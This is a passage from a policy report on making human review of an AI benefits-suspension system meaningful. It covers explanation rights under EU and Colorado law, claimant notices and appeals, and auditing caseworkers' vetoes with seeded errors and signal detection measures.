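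Experience of doing the work does not necessarily prepare people to oversee it. The 12 participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops on AI-graded tests had all graded before, which may be why so many rechecked every test. One said the layout of the answers had brought back old habits. When they designed their own screens, two of the four groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests, so that nobody would feel they had to regrade them all. One group separated finding errors from fixing them.

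The benefits agency should keep its approve button. The graders were looking for faults in a large batch, whereas each suspension needs its own decision before the payment stops. The agency's specification already separates detection from correction.

The participants also wanted contact with colleagues and work that mattered. One found the task more satisfying after deciding to look for students whom the AI had wrongly failed. The agency could hold a short weekly meeting about unusual files and tell caseworkers when a veto has kept someone's income going. Both would cost little, but the workshops didn't test whether either raises the catch rate.

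Rotation has just as little evidence to support it. The EDPS checklist recommends moving operators between tasks to prevent habituation, and occasionally testing how they decide without the system. People in Anthropic's test blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which is a reason to split the six review hours into two blocks with other work between them. Moving caseworkers to another department every few months would be riskier, because the department they left would lose their knowledge of wage records.

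The table separates the arrangements that have experimental support from those that rest mainly on judgment.

| Arrangement | Support |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes per file and at most 30 files a day | Patent examiners' records support allowing more time, while experiments on time pressure conflict. The agency has to measure its own figure |
| Original wage record next to the score | Experiments support evidence that lets people verify the answer |
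| No extra work after a veto | One large experiment found fewer missed errors, but more false rejections |
| A written fact from the record for every approval | Judgment |
| No targets for approvals, vetoes or files per hour | Judgment, informed by cases such as NaviHealth and Robodebt |
| No discipline for a reasonable veto that proves wrong | Judgment |
| An answer on the facts before the score appears | Experiments with crowd workers, over short sessions |
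| Training on known errors | Experiments, with partial effects |
| Two review blocks a day and weekly meetings | Judgment |

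## Explanation and human review for the person affected

Ilse Brandt knows that she has never worked at the warehouse, but a caseworker has to notice a name on a record or phone an employer to find that out. Affected people often know such facts, for example that a large payment was back pay or that the savings in an account belong to a sister. When the UK government looked at why tribunals overturned its disability benefit decisions in the 2010s, it found that judges most often cited the claimant's own oral evidence.

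Brandt can use what she knows only if the agency tells her which wage it relied on. If it tells her that her "circumstances have changed", she may assume the problem is her move in April and send in her new lease.

Brandt and the caseworker therefore need different explanations. The caseworker needs to know about error rates, known faults and missing inputs to judge whether the proposal is right, while Brandt needs a reason specific enough to dispute and a way to get her answer to someone who can change the decision.

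Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's draft rules, gives an example from hiring. An applicant who hears only that the employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to check. If the applicant knows that the employer wanted a year of relevant experience and that its records showed only four months, they can argue that the records are wrong, that the employer misapplied its requirement or that it drew the wrong conclusion.

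Thornhill also separates the factors that produced a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. In Brandt's case, the wage and the move produced the score, but the agency's reason for stopping her money is that her income is over the limit. If the agency listed both factors as reasons, she might waste time defending the move. If it mentioned only the wage, she would never learn that moving house had helped to put her on the list. The agency should give her both the factors behind the score and its reason for stopping the money, and label them clearly.

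### The right to an explanation in EU law

In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice set out what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated the customer a poor risk. The customer asked the credit agency how it had reached that result.

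Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that a company might meet the standard with a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result.

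The word "actually" in this standard rules out both a general leaflet about how the benefits agency's model works and a fluent rationale with an invented link between Brandt's move and a new job.

Austrian law generally let companies refuse access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the court also held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as Moreau's wage in Brandt's file.

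The right covers the automated decisions that Article 22 regulates. If the agency's caseworkers review each file properly, the agency can argue that Brandt has no right to this explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills that gap by giving people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk systems in Annex III and applies when a deployer bases a decision on their output, whether or not a human was involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. But Article 86 sets no deadline and gives no right to have anyone reconsider the decision. It also depends on the high-risk classification, and legislators have postponed the rules for that classification to December 2027, so people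 may not be able to rely on it before then.

### Colorado's notices and deadlines

The Colorado General Assembly's statute requires a deployer to send a plain-language description of an adverse decision, and of the system's role in it, within 30 days after the decision. The same notice must explain how to get more information, correct the data and ask for a human review.

The statute doesn't expressly require the deployer to give its reasons. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* required the principal reasons "with specificity". Under that draft, citing internal standards would not be enough, and a deployer that could not explain how the system had influenced the decision would be in breach. Staney's summary of the rules adopted in November mentions the system's role but not the principal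 reasons, so deployers should check whether the adopted text still requires them.

The draft's examples are uneven. It accepted "credit score and length of employment" as specific, but an applicant who reads that still doesn't know which figure the lender used. An example about a grant for home buyers is much better because it states that the applicant's income was above the programme's limit of $75,000, which the applicant can check against a payslip.

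Staney lists these deadlines in the adopted rules, which were not yet final in early December:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Send the notice | 30 days after the decision |
| Answer a request for more information | 15 days |
| Confirm a request for human review | 10 days |
| Finish the review | 45 days |

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft gave deployers ten business days to answer a request for information sent by post or email, so at least one figure later changed. A deployer can take up to 30 days to send the notice, 15 to answer questions and 45 to finish the review, so someone who replies immediately at each stage could wait 90 days for a result, or three monthly payments at the benefits agency. The August draft would have reduced the effect of this delay by requiring deployers to suspend the adverse outcome during a review "where possible".

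Deployers owe the review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". The August draft listed factors to weigh, including the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the cost of the review and the deployer's capacity. The deployer had to prove that a review would be unreasonable. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the decision was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. If an agency stops someone's income support, paying the arrears later doesn't undo an eviction, although the agency might argue that it makes the decision reversible. The draft treated a landlord's refusal to renew a lease as covered.

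The scope of the review can depend on what the person writes in the request. In one example from the draft, a shop's software refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and doesn't have to look at the underlying evidence. A review like that would leave Brandt without income, because the agency's model also worked properly. In the draft's housing example, described earlier, the tenant got a fuller review after spotting what the data left out and sending it in. Brandt would likewise have to point to the wage, which she can't do if the notice doesn't mention it.

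The law lets people correct factual errors but not scores or predictions. Brandt could not demand a score lower than 0.91, but she could have the wage removed, and the score would then fall. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's regulations on automated decisions don't mention correction, although people there can obtain the specific output and learn how the business used it.

Crenshaw objected to a rule in Colorado's October draft that required deployers to disclose the score on request. Competitors or fraudsters might use scores to work out how a model operates, so the US Chamber of Commerce wanted deployers to disclose only the categories of data behind them. The fraud risk is real for some models, but Thornhill's applicant could do nothing with the categories. For Brandt, the disputed record is much more useful than the score, and disclosing the record reveals very little about the model.

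Staney reports a ban on AI assistance in a requested review. The ban makes sense for someone in Brandt's position, because a second model that read the same wage record would probably make the same mistake.

### Two notices for one suspension

Suppose a caseworker compares the claimant number and the amount on the wage record, overlooks Moreau's name and approves Brandt's suspension on 10 June. Her next payment is due on 30 June. A poor notice might read:

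> We used an automated system to review your circumstances and have suspended your income support under our eligibility policy. We considered employment and address data. If you disagree, you may appeal in writing within 30 days, with supporting documents.

Nothing in it is false. But Brandt can't tell what to dispute or which documents would help, and she may take "suspended" to mean that the matter is settled. A better notice would be:

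> **We plan to stop your income support from 30 June.** Nordhafen Warehouse reported a wage of €1,900 for May under your claimant number, and the income limit is €1,500 a month. Software selected your case because of this wage and because you moved in April. Moving does not affect your right to income support. A caseworker checked the amount and the claimant number on the wage record and approved the decision. If this is wrong, you can call us, reply to our text message or return the enclosed slip. For example, you may never have worked there, or the wage may include back pay, which does not count. One sentence is enough, and you do not need to send documents. **If you contact us by 29 June, we will keep paying you while we check.** Someone who did not make this decision will answer within 30 days. The advice centre listed overleaf can help with your appeal and is free and independent of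 us.

The agency writes "under your claimant number" because that is all it knows. "Nordhafen Warehouse paid you €1,900" would have been untrue. The notice also states exactly what the caseworker checked, so an adviser might notice that nobody had compared the names, and an agency whose caseworkers approve files unread could not honestly send it.

The notice doesn't include the score, the Shapley values or the model's error rate, because they would push the wage further down the page. Brandt can ask for them.

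Continuing to pay people while they appeal costs the agency little. After the caseworkers' vetoes, 400 wrong suspensions and 8,550 correct ones go ahead each month. Suppose 100 of the wrongly suspended people appeal, along with 25 of the correctly suspended. If each appeal takes a month and €50 of staff time, the 125 appeals cost €6,250, and the 25 correctly suspended people receive €7,500 in overpayments. If continued payment prevents the whole €2,000 loss for each of the 100 wrongly suspended people, it saves €200,000. More people will probably appeal if they are paid while they do, but the savings exceed the costs until about 557 correctly suspended people appeal each month.

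### Brandt's appeal

1. On 13 June, Brandt phones and says that she has never worked at the warehouse. The call handler records this as an appeal, and the software keeps her payment running.
2. On 16 June, a reviewer who has no connection with the first decision opens the original wage record and sees the name J. Moreau. The reviewer calls the warehouse's payroll office, which confirms that it mistyped one digit.
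3. The reviewer cancels the suspension and moves the wage to Moreau's record. A second employee confirms the correction. The software then runs the model again, and Brandt's score falls to 0.12.
4. On 18 June, the agency writes to Brandt that the wage belonged to someone else, that it has removed the wage from her record and that she will receive her full payment on 30 June.

Brandt never had to prove that she didn't work at the warehouse, which would have been difficult. The agency could settle the question with one call. For similar cases, the Colorado Department of Law's August draft had a rule that a person's own statement is enough to establish that data is wrong if the deployer got the data from someone else and has no documents to support it.

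The reviewer decides before the model runs again, because on the old data it would only repeat its score of 0.91.

The letter leaves out Moreau's name, because Brandt doesn't need it to understand the outcome. Moreau now has a €1,900 wage on file and may appear on next month's list. That would be a new proposal, and Moreau should get the same kind of notice.

If the warehouse had confirmed that the wage was Brandt's, the agency would have had to tell her what it checked, why that settled the matter and how to appeal to an independent tribunal. Under the August draft, the reviewer's reasons had to refer to her evidence, and a general account of how the model works would not have been enough.

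### What appeal figures can't tell an agency

Most people don't appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run option in the US public health insurance programme for older people, treatment often needs the insurer's approval in advance. According to the health research group KFF, insurers denied about 4.1 million requests for approval in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. The figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved.

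About 80% of appealed denials were reversed, but these reversals made up only 9% of all denials, or about 380,000. Another 88.5% were never appealed, so nobody reconsidered them, and the 80% rate can't be assumed to hold for them. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed ones were right, to 98%, if all of them were wrong.

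People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. A doctor who knows a request meets the rules has more reason to spend an hour on the paperwork. Some reversals happen because the doctor supplies a missing document, and in those cases the insurer may have been right to refuse based on the information it had.

A random sample of denials gives a better estimate. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 250 requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied during one week in June 2019. About 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80%, although insurers' practices may have changed since 2019. At that rate, 4.1 million denials a year would still include more than 500,000 wrong ones.

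Patients who sued UnitedHealth in 2023 over naviHealth's nursing-home algorithm alleged an error rate of 90%, which they wrongly inferred from the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, appeals had shown fewer than one denial in 500 to be wrong. The true error rate may have been high, but so few appeals couldn't establish it.

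At the benefits agency, 400 of the 8,950 suspensions were wrong, or 4.5%. But if the appeals office decides every case correctly, it reverses 100 of the 125 suspensions appealed, or 80%. The appeal record would be the same if 2,000 suspensions had been wrong and only 5% of the people wrongly suspended had appealed. A manager therefore can't tell from the reversal rate or the number of appeals how often the caseworkers are wrong.

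Reversals are still useful for finding the causes of errors. If 30 of the 100 successful appeals involve a wage filed under the wrong number, the agency has a fault to fix, whatever the overall error rate is.

### Who has to find the errors

Critics of appeal rights argue that they make the people with the least time, money and confidence responsible for correcting an institution's mistakes. The public administration scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan use the term "administrative burdens" for the difficulties of dealing with the state, including the effort of learning the rules, the paperwork and the stress. Someone who has just lost their income has to deal with all of these when they are already under strain.

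Robodebt is the clearest example of shifting the burden of proof onto the person affected. The Australian government estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, then asked them to disprove the resulting debts, sometimes with payslips that were years old. HMRC likewise asked thousands of eligible parents to prove where they lived, though it could have confirmed this for many of them from its own payroll records.

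The objection is right about appeals that replace checking. Suppose the benefits agency dismissed its caseworkers and a quarter of the wrongly suspended people appealed, as now. Appeals would correct 250 of the 1,000 errors and leave 750 people without money they were owed. With both the veto and appeals, 300 people are left without it. Those 300 probably include many of the people least able to deal with a letter from the agency.

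An agency that learns about its faults only from appeals will tend to fix the ones that affect claimants confident enough to appeal.

Abolishing appeals would leave Brandt worse off, though, because her caseworker had already missed the error. Even a careful caseworker will also lack some facts unless the claimant supplies them. The better reply to the objection is to ask less of claimants. Brandt had to recognise that a statement was wrong and make one phone call, while the agency found the evidence and kept paying her. Claimants who are ill or can't read the notice will need more help. The agency could phone those it knows about before their payments stop, and let an adviser or relative appeal for them.

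The agency can also use one person's appeal to help people who didn't appeal. After Brandt's call, staff could search every recent suspension for a wage record whose name doesn't match the claimant's. If 80 of the 300 remaining errors were of this kind, the search could find all 80, and the agency could restore those payments.

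## Testing whether the veto is real

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites UK government research in which 84% of AI adopters said they checked automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, so an agency that wants to know whether its veto catches errors has to test it.

### Two caseworkers with the same veto rate

The benefits agency's caseworkers veto 1,050 suspensions a month, of which 600 are wrong and 450 are correct. If they stopped reading the files and vetoed 10.5% of all suspensions at random, the veto rate would stay the same, but only 105 of the vetoed suspensions would be wrong.

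*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing its work. A high veto rate proves much less than a rate of zero, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

The veto rate mixes together a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong proposals from correct ones, and their response bias, which is how readily they report an error on a given amount of evidence. Signal detection theory separates the two, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

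In the standard version of the theory, every file looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who vetoes those above some cut-off. The wrong proposals form one bell curve of suspicion and the correct ones another, with the same width. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks, so a higher *c* means that the reviewer demands more evidence before vetoing:

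*d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false veto rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false veto rate)]*

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For the agency's caseworkers, *z*(60%) is 0.25 and *z*(5%) is −1.64, so *d′* is about 1.9. For random vetoes the two rates are equal and *d′* is 0.

| Caseworkers | Catch rate | False veto rate | Vetoes a month | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
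|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed so far | 60% | 5% | 1,050 | 1.9 | 0.70 |
| Vetoing at random | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1,050 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Complacent | 30% | 2% | 480 | 1.5 | 1.29 |
| Distrustful | 75% | 20% | 2,550 | 1.5 | 0.08 |

The complacent and distrustful caseworkers from the earlier section are equally good at recognising errors. They differ only in how much evidence they want before they veto a decision, so more training in reading wage records would not address the main problem with either group. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that measures of accuracy and agreement can hide a shift in this threshold.

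The best cut-off depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula. On the agency's figures, caseworkers with a sensitivity of 1.9 should set *c* at about 0.16. They would then catch 79% of errors and block 13% of correct suspensions, which would save €144,000 a month compared with their present results. In effect, they now veto only when the chance of an error reaches about 29%, although a veto is worthwhile from 13%. This suggests that the agency could gain a lot just by telling caseworkers to veto at a lower chance of error, though it assumes that the bell curves describe the caseworkers well.

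To calculate any of this, the agency needs the catch rate and the false veto rate, and its ordinary records contain neither.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known error, placed among real cases. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it.

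To estimate a catch rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the agency needs:

*1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 93 seeded cases*

That is enough for the team as a whole. Measuring each of the 17 caseworkers this precisely takes 93 cases per person, or about eight a month each for a year. One month's result says little about a caseworker. Someone who catches 60% of errors in the long run has about a 17% chance of catching three or fewer out of eight. If all 17 caseworkers performed at that level, about three would look incompetent in a typical month through bad luck. Small samples also produce perfect scores, for which *d′* is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the hits and one to the total, so eight out of eight becomes 8.5 out of 9, or 94%.

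The best evidence on seeding is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 threats per screener were enough to roughly separate stronger from weaker screeners. Decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining, need a more reliable measure, which took at least 159 threats per screener and sometimes more than 300.

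Screeners who found more projected threats were also more likely to stop people the airport had sent through with real prohibited items. But screeners found projected threats more often than real ones. An earlier study had found that about a third of projected images looked unrealistic, and scores rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners came to recognise the images. An agency's seeded catch rate is therefore probably an overestimate, and is more useful for comparing this year with last year than for estimating how many real errors get through.

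The agency can make realistic seeds by copying errors it has already corrected and changing the personal details. The set has to contain both easy and hard errors, in roughly the proportions found in real files. It also needs seeded correct proposals, because a caseworker who vetoed everything would have a perfect catch rate.

Baum and Laux count watching without intervening as oversight because the person would have stopped a defective output. Deliberately inserting an error into an output shows whether a caseworker would stop it.

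### Keeping seeded cases safe and fair

A badly designed test case, planted among real ones, could stop a real person's income. Evans and colleagues hid 100 mammograms with known results in a hospital's routine work. They gave the mammograms fictitious names and numbers and prevented anyone from filing an official interpretation of them. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were tests. They found out only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on one, and none said they had spotted a test case before then.

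The benefits agency should likewise invent the claimants, give them no bank account and make the payment system reject their files. It should never plant an error in a real claimant's record. Caseworkers may phone the employer, so an auditor has to answer the call and pose as the payroll office.

Caseworkers should know that seeding happens and what the agency does with the results. If a manager used eight cases to discipline someone, staff would hunt for seeds instead of checking files. The timing of feedback also needs care. Airport software tells screeners at once whether a threat was a projected image, and Buser and colleagues note that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once they learn it contains no test image. The agency could give feedback weekly instead.

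Too many seeds would change the behaviour they are meant to measure, since people find more errors when errors are common. Eight seeds a month for each caseworker comes to 136, which adds little to the 1,000 errors already on the list. With the better model, which makes only 100 errors, the same seeds would more than double the total. The agency would then have to add seeds more slowly and wait longer for a result.

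### Second reviews, hidden outputs and changed scores

Seeds can contain only the kinds of error that someone has already discovered. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends also auditing a sample of agreements, which at the agency are approved suspensions. Like the second caseworker described earlier, the reviewer shouldn't see the score or the first answer, and the sample should include some vetoed files.

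If the agency rechecks 500 of its 8,950 monthly approvals, it can expect to find about 22 wrongful suspensions, which implies roughly 400 in total. It must restore those 22 payments immediately. If it also investigates a sample of vetoes, it can estimate that about 600 were justified, which puts the catch rate at about 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. This only works if the second check is much more thorough than the first. If the second reviewers also caught only 60% of the errors, they would find about 13, and the agency would put its catch rate at 71%. The second reviewers need perhaps 40 minutes per file and should phone every employer.

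Neither of these tests measures how much the output influences caseworkers. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS briefing. If officers would have reached the same answer 94% of the time without seeing the recommendation, the system barely affected their decisions. If the figure would have been only 60%, the system changed many of them.

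The agency can test how the model's output affects caseworkers' judgment by giving them closed files with no score and no sign of whether the model flagged them. The set has to include files the model never flagged, or caseworkers will know that every file is a proposed suspension. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) reviews trials in which some people repeatedly decide with an algorithm's help and others repeatedly decide without it. Separate groups are preferable here too, because a caseworker who has just spent a month with the scores may keep judging files the same way without them. If caseworkers catch clearly more errors without the output, the output is making them worse at finding the model's mistakes.

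The most direct way to test whether the system's output influences caseworkers is to change the output while keeping the evidence the same. Auditors prepare two copies of a closed file, identical except that one shows a score of 0.65 and the other 0.95, and give them to different caseworkers. With 200 decisions on each version, a difference of about seven percentage points in the veto rate is unlikely to be chance.

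Some response to the score is reasonable, because a higher score normally means an error is less likely. The test is clearest on files like Ilse Brandt's, where a name on the wage record settles the matter and the score should make no difference. For other files, auditors can use conflicting scores from two equally accurate versions of the model. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), on college admissions, uses "algorithmic sensitivity" to mean how much such arbitrary modelling choices affect human decisions. Low algorithmic sensitivity doesn't prove that the decisions are right, since a caseworker who approves everything also ignores the score.

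The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, suggests a "mystery shopping" exercise in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. It gives no further detail, but the agency could use closed files to test whether caseworkers abandon a justified veto when the software produces a plausible argument against it.

### What time and access logs can prove

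Logs of review times and opened records are easy to collect and cover every case. An average review time can hide rushed decisions, so an auditor should look at the whole distribution. A caseworker who spends 20 minutes on half the files and five seconds on the rest averages about ten minutes. If nobody opened the wage record before a suspension was approved, nobody examined the evidence, whatever the written procedure requires. But long review times and opened records don't prove that anyone thought about the case, because a caseworker can leave a file open over lunch.

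The auditor should also compare vetoes with payments. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends analysing afterwards whether reviewers could alter outcomes. If the caseworkers vetoed 1,050 suspensions and 200 of the claimants lost their income anyway, the caseworkers have less power than their job description gives them.

Staff or managers can improve each of these figures without improving the review:

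| Measure | How to game it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rate | Managers set a quota of disagreements | Set no target, and check whether vetoes were justified |
| Seeded catch rate | Managers choose obvious errors, or staff share descriptions of the seeds | Outside auditors choose the seeds and replace those that nearly everyone finds |
| Blind second review | Managers appoint lenient or hurried second reviewers | Auditors settle the facts with employers |
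| Decisions without the output | Caseworkers take extra care because they know it is a test | Give both groups test files under the same conditions and time limits |
| Changed scores | Managers use only easy files | Auditors draw files at random from several levels of difficulty |
| Time and access logs | Caseworkers open every record without reading it | Require a fact from the record, such as the name on it |

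### Results for different groups

An average catch rate can hide a group whose errors reviewers often miss. Of the agency's 1,000 wrong proposals, 500 concern people with irregular earnings. If caseworkers caught 40% of these errors and 80% of the others, they would catch 60% overall. About 100 seeded errors from each group are enough to estimate each group's catch rate to within 10 percentage points. The EDPS briefing also recommends sampling across groups when reviewers check only some decisions, because a system may perform worse for some people.

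The agency has to decide in advance what it would count as unfair. Langer and colleagues make this a condition of applying signal detection to unfairness. A standard of equal catch rates would still leave people with irregular earnings worse off, because the model makes more mistakes about them. If caseworkers caught 60% of the errors in both groups, 10% of the proposals about irregular earnings would end in a wrongful suspension, compared with 2.5% of the others. An agency that wants equal outcomes must put more effort into reviewing the files of people with irregular earnings or improve the model.

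### Records and auditors

For every proposal, the agency should keep the model version, the score, the page the caseworker saw, the records opened, the time spent, both of the caseworker's answers and what happened to the payment. These records would also support a rebuttal under Colorado's rules. The ICO's toolkit recommends recording each test's sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and reporting the results to senior management. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, adds that public bodies and their suppliers should record who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action.

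Setting the target beforehand matters because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards, a deployer could defend any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible one. They compare two ways to check compliance, checklists and experiments. A checklist is cheap, but an agency can tick "staff have received training on automation bias" without knowing whether the training worked. Experiments measure effectiveness, but they cost more and require expertise, and their results may not carry over to another workplace. They suggest using an experiment when a checklist leaves the answer unclear.

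That is sensible for a small employer that may not have 93 errors to copy, and several employers using the same software could share a test set. An agency that stops thousands of people's incomes each month cannot claim to have too few errors, and seeding 93 cases takes less than 19 hours of caseworkers' time.

The people who run the model or manage the caseworkers shouldn't also judge whether the veto works. The EDPS briefing calls for regular external audits and describes a proposal by Johann Laux, a legal scholar, to limit the terms of people in supervisory roles and publish test results. The agency should publish the results and the method but keep the test files private, because releasing them could help staff recognise the seeds. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat the tests. The agency could seed continuously and run the full set once a year and after any model update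 or large change of staff.

### What to do when the veto fails

The tests can help the agency choose a remedy. If caseworkers find errors without the score but miss them with it, the agency can hide the score for longer. If they find errors in closed files but not in the live queue, they probably need more time. If they fail on one kind of case, the agency should stop the model from proposing those suspensions until a new test shows an improvement. If they can't find errors even with more time and no score, the files may not contain the evidence, in which case better review won't help.

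If repairs fail and the agency can't find a kind of case that the reviewers handle well, it should withdraw the system. The ICO's toolkit recommends having a fallback ready, such as manual processing, and agreeing how long it will last while developers fix the fault. Whatever the remedy, the agency has to recheck suspensions that caseworkers already approved, because the people affected may still be without money.

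### An audit of the benefits agency

Before the audit, the agency and an outside auditor agree on what would count as meaningful oversight. Vetoes must take effect, caseworkers must open the wage record in at least 90% of the files they approve, and the 95% range for the share of seeded errors they catch must lie entirely above 50%. The 50% threshold reflects a judgement that a check should find more errors than it misses, and is not set by law. The agency and auditor also agree that caseworkers should catch at least half of the errors in each earnings group.

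The auditor runs the tests over three months. The 600 seeded cases make up about 2% of the files.

| Test | Result | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 200 seeded errors, half about irregular earnings | 60% vetoed | 54% to 66% |
| 400 seeded correct proposals | 5% vetoed | 3% to 7% |
| Thorough second check of 500 approvals and 200 vetoes | Real catch rate of 60% | 50% to 70% |
| 200 errors in closed files, without the output | 64% caught | 57% to 71% |
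| Score changed from 0.65 to 0.95, 200 decisions on each | Veto rate falls from 12% to 8% | From a fall of 10 points to a rise of 2 |
| Access logs | Wage record opened in 96% of approved files | Complete count |
| Payment records | Every veto kept the payment running | Complete count |

The auditor can conclude that the veto is meaningful, and can be almost certain that it isn't nominal. Caseworkers who vetoed 10.5% of files at random would have stopped about 21 of the 200 seeded errors, but these caseworkers stopped 120. Their sensitivity is about 1.6 even at the unfavourable ends of the first two ranges.

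The auditor can be less sure how good the veto is. The seeded errors may have been easier to catch than real ones, although the second check gave the same catch rate. Caseworkers knew they were being audited and may have been more careful than usual. The score may also have a modest influence on decisions, but a sample of 400 was too small to confirm it. Of the four conditions for effective oversight, the tests provide the least evidence about intentions, which the auditor can judge only from interviews and from how managers treat people who veto.

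The veto also fails the agreed standard for one group. Caseworkers caught 80 of the 100 seeded errors about ordinary wages but only 40 of the 100 about irregular earnings (range 30% to 50%). At a 40% catch rate, 300 people with irregular earnings wrongly lose their income each month, at a cost of €600,000. Correct suspensions in the same group save €427,500 in overpayments, before the cost of review. The agency should therefore stop proposing suspensions for people with irregular earnings. If the false veto rate stays at 5%, these suspensions are worthwhile only when caseworkers catch more than about 59% of the errors. The agency should use closed files to test whether caseworkers can do so before it resumes.
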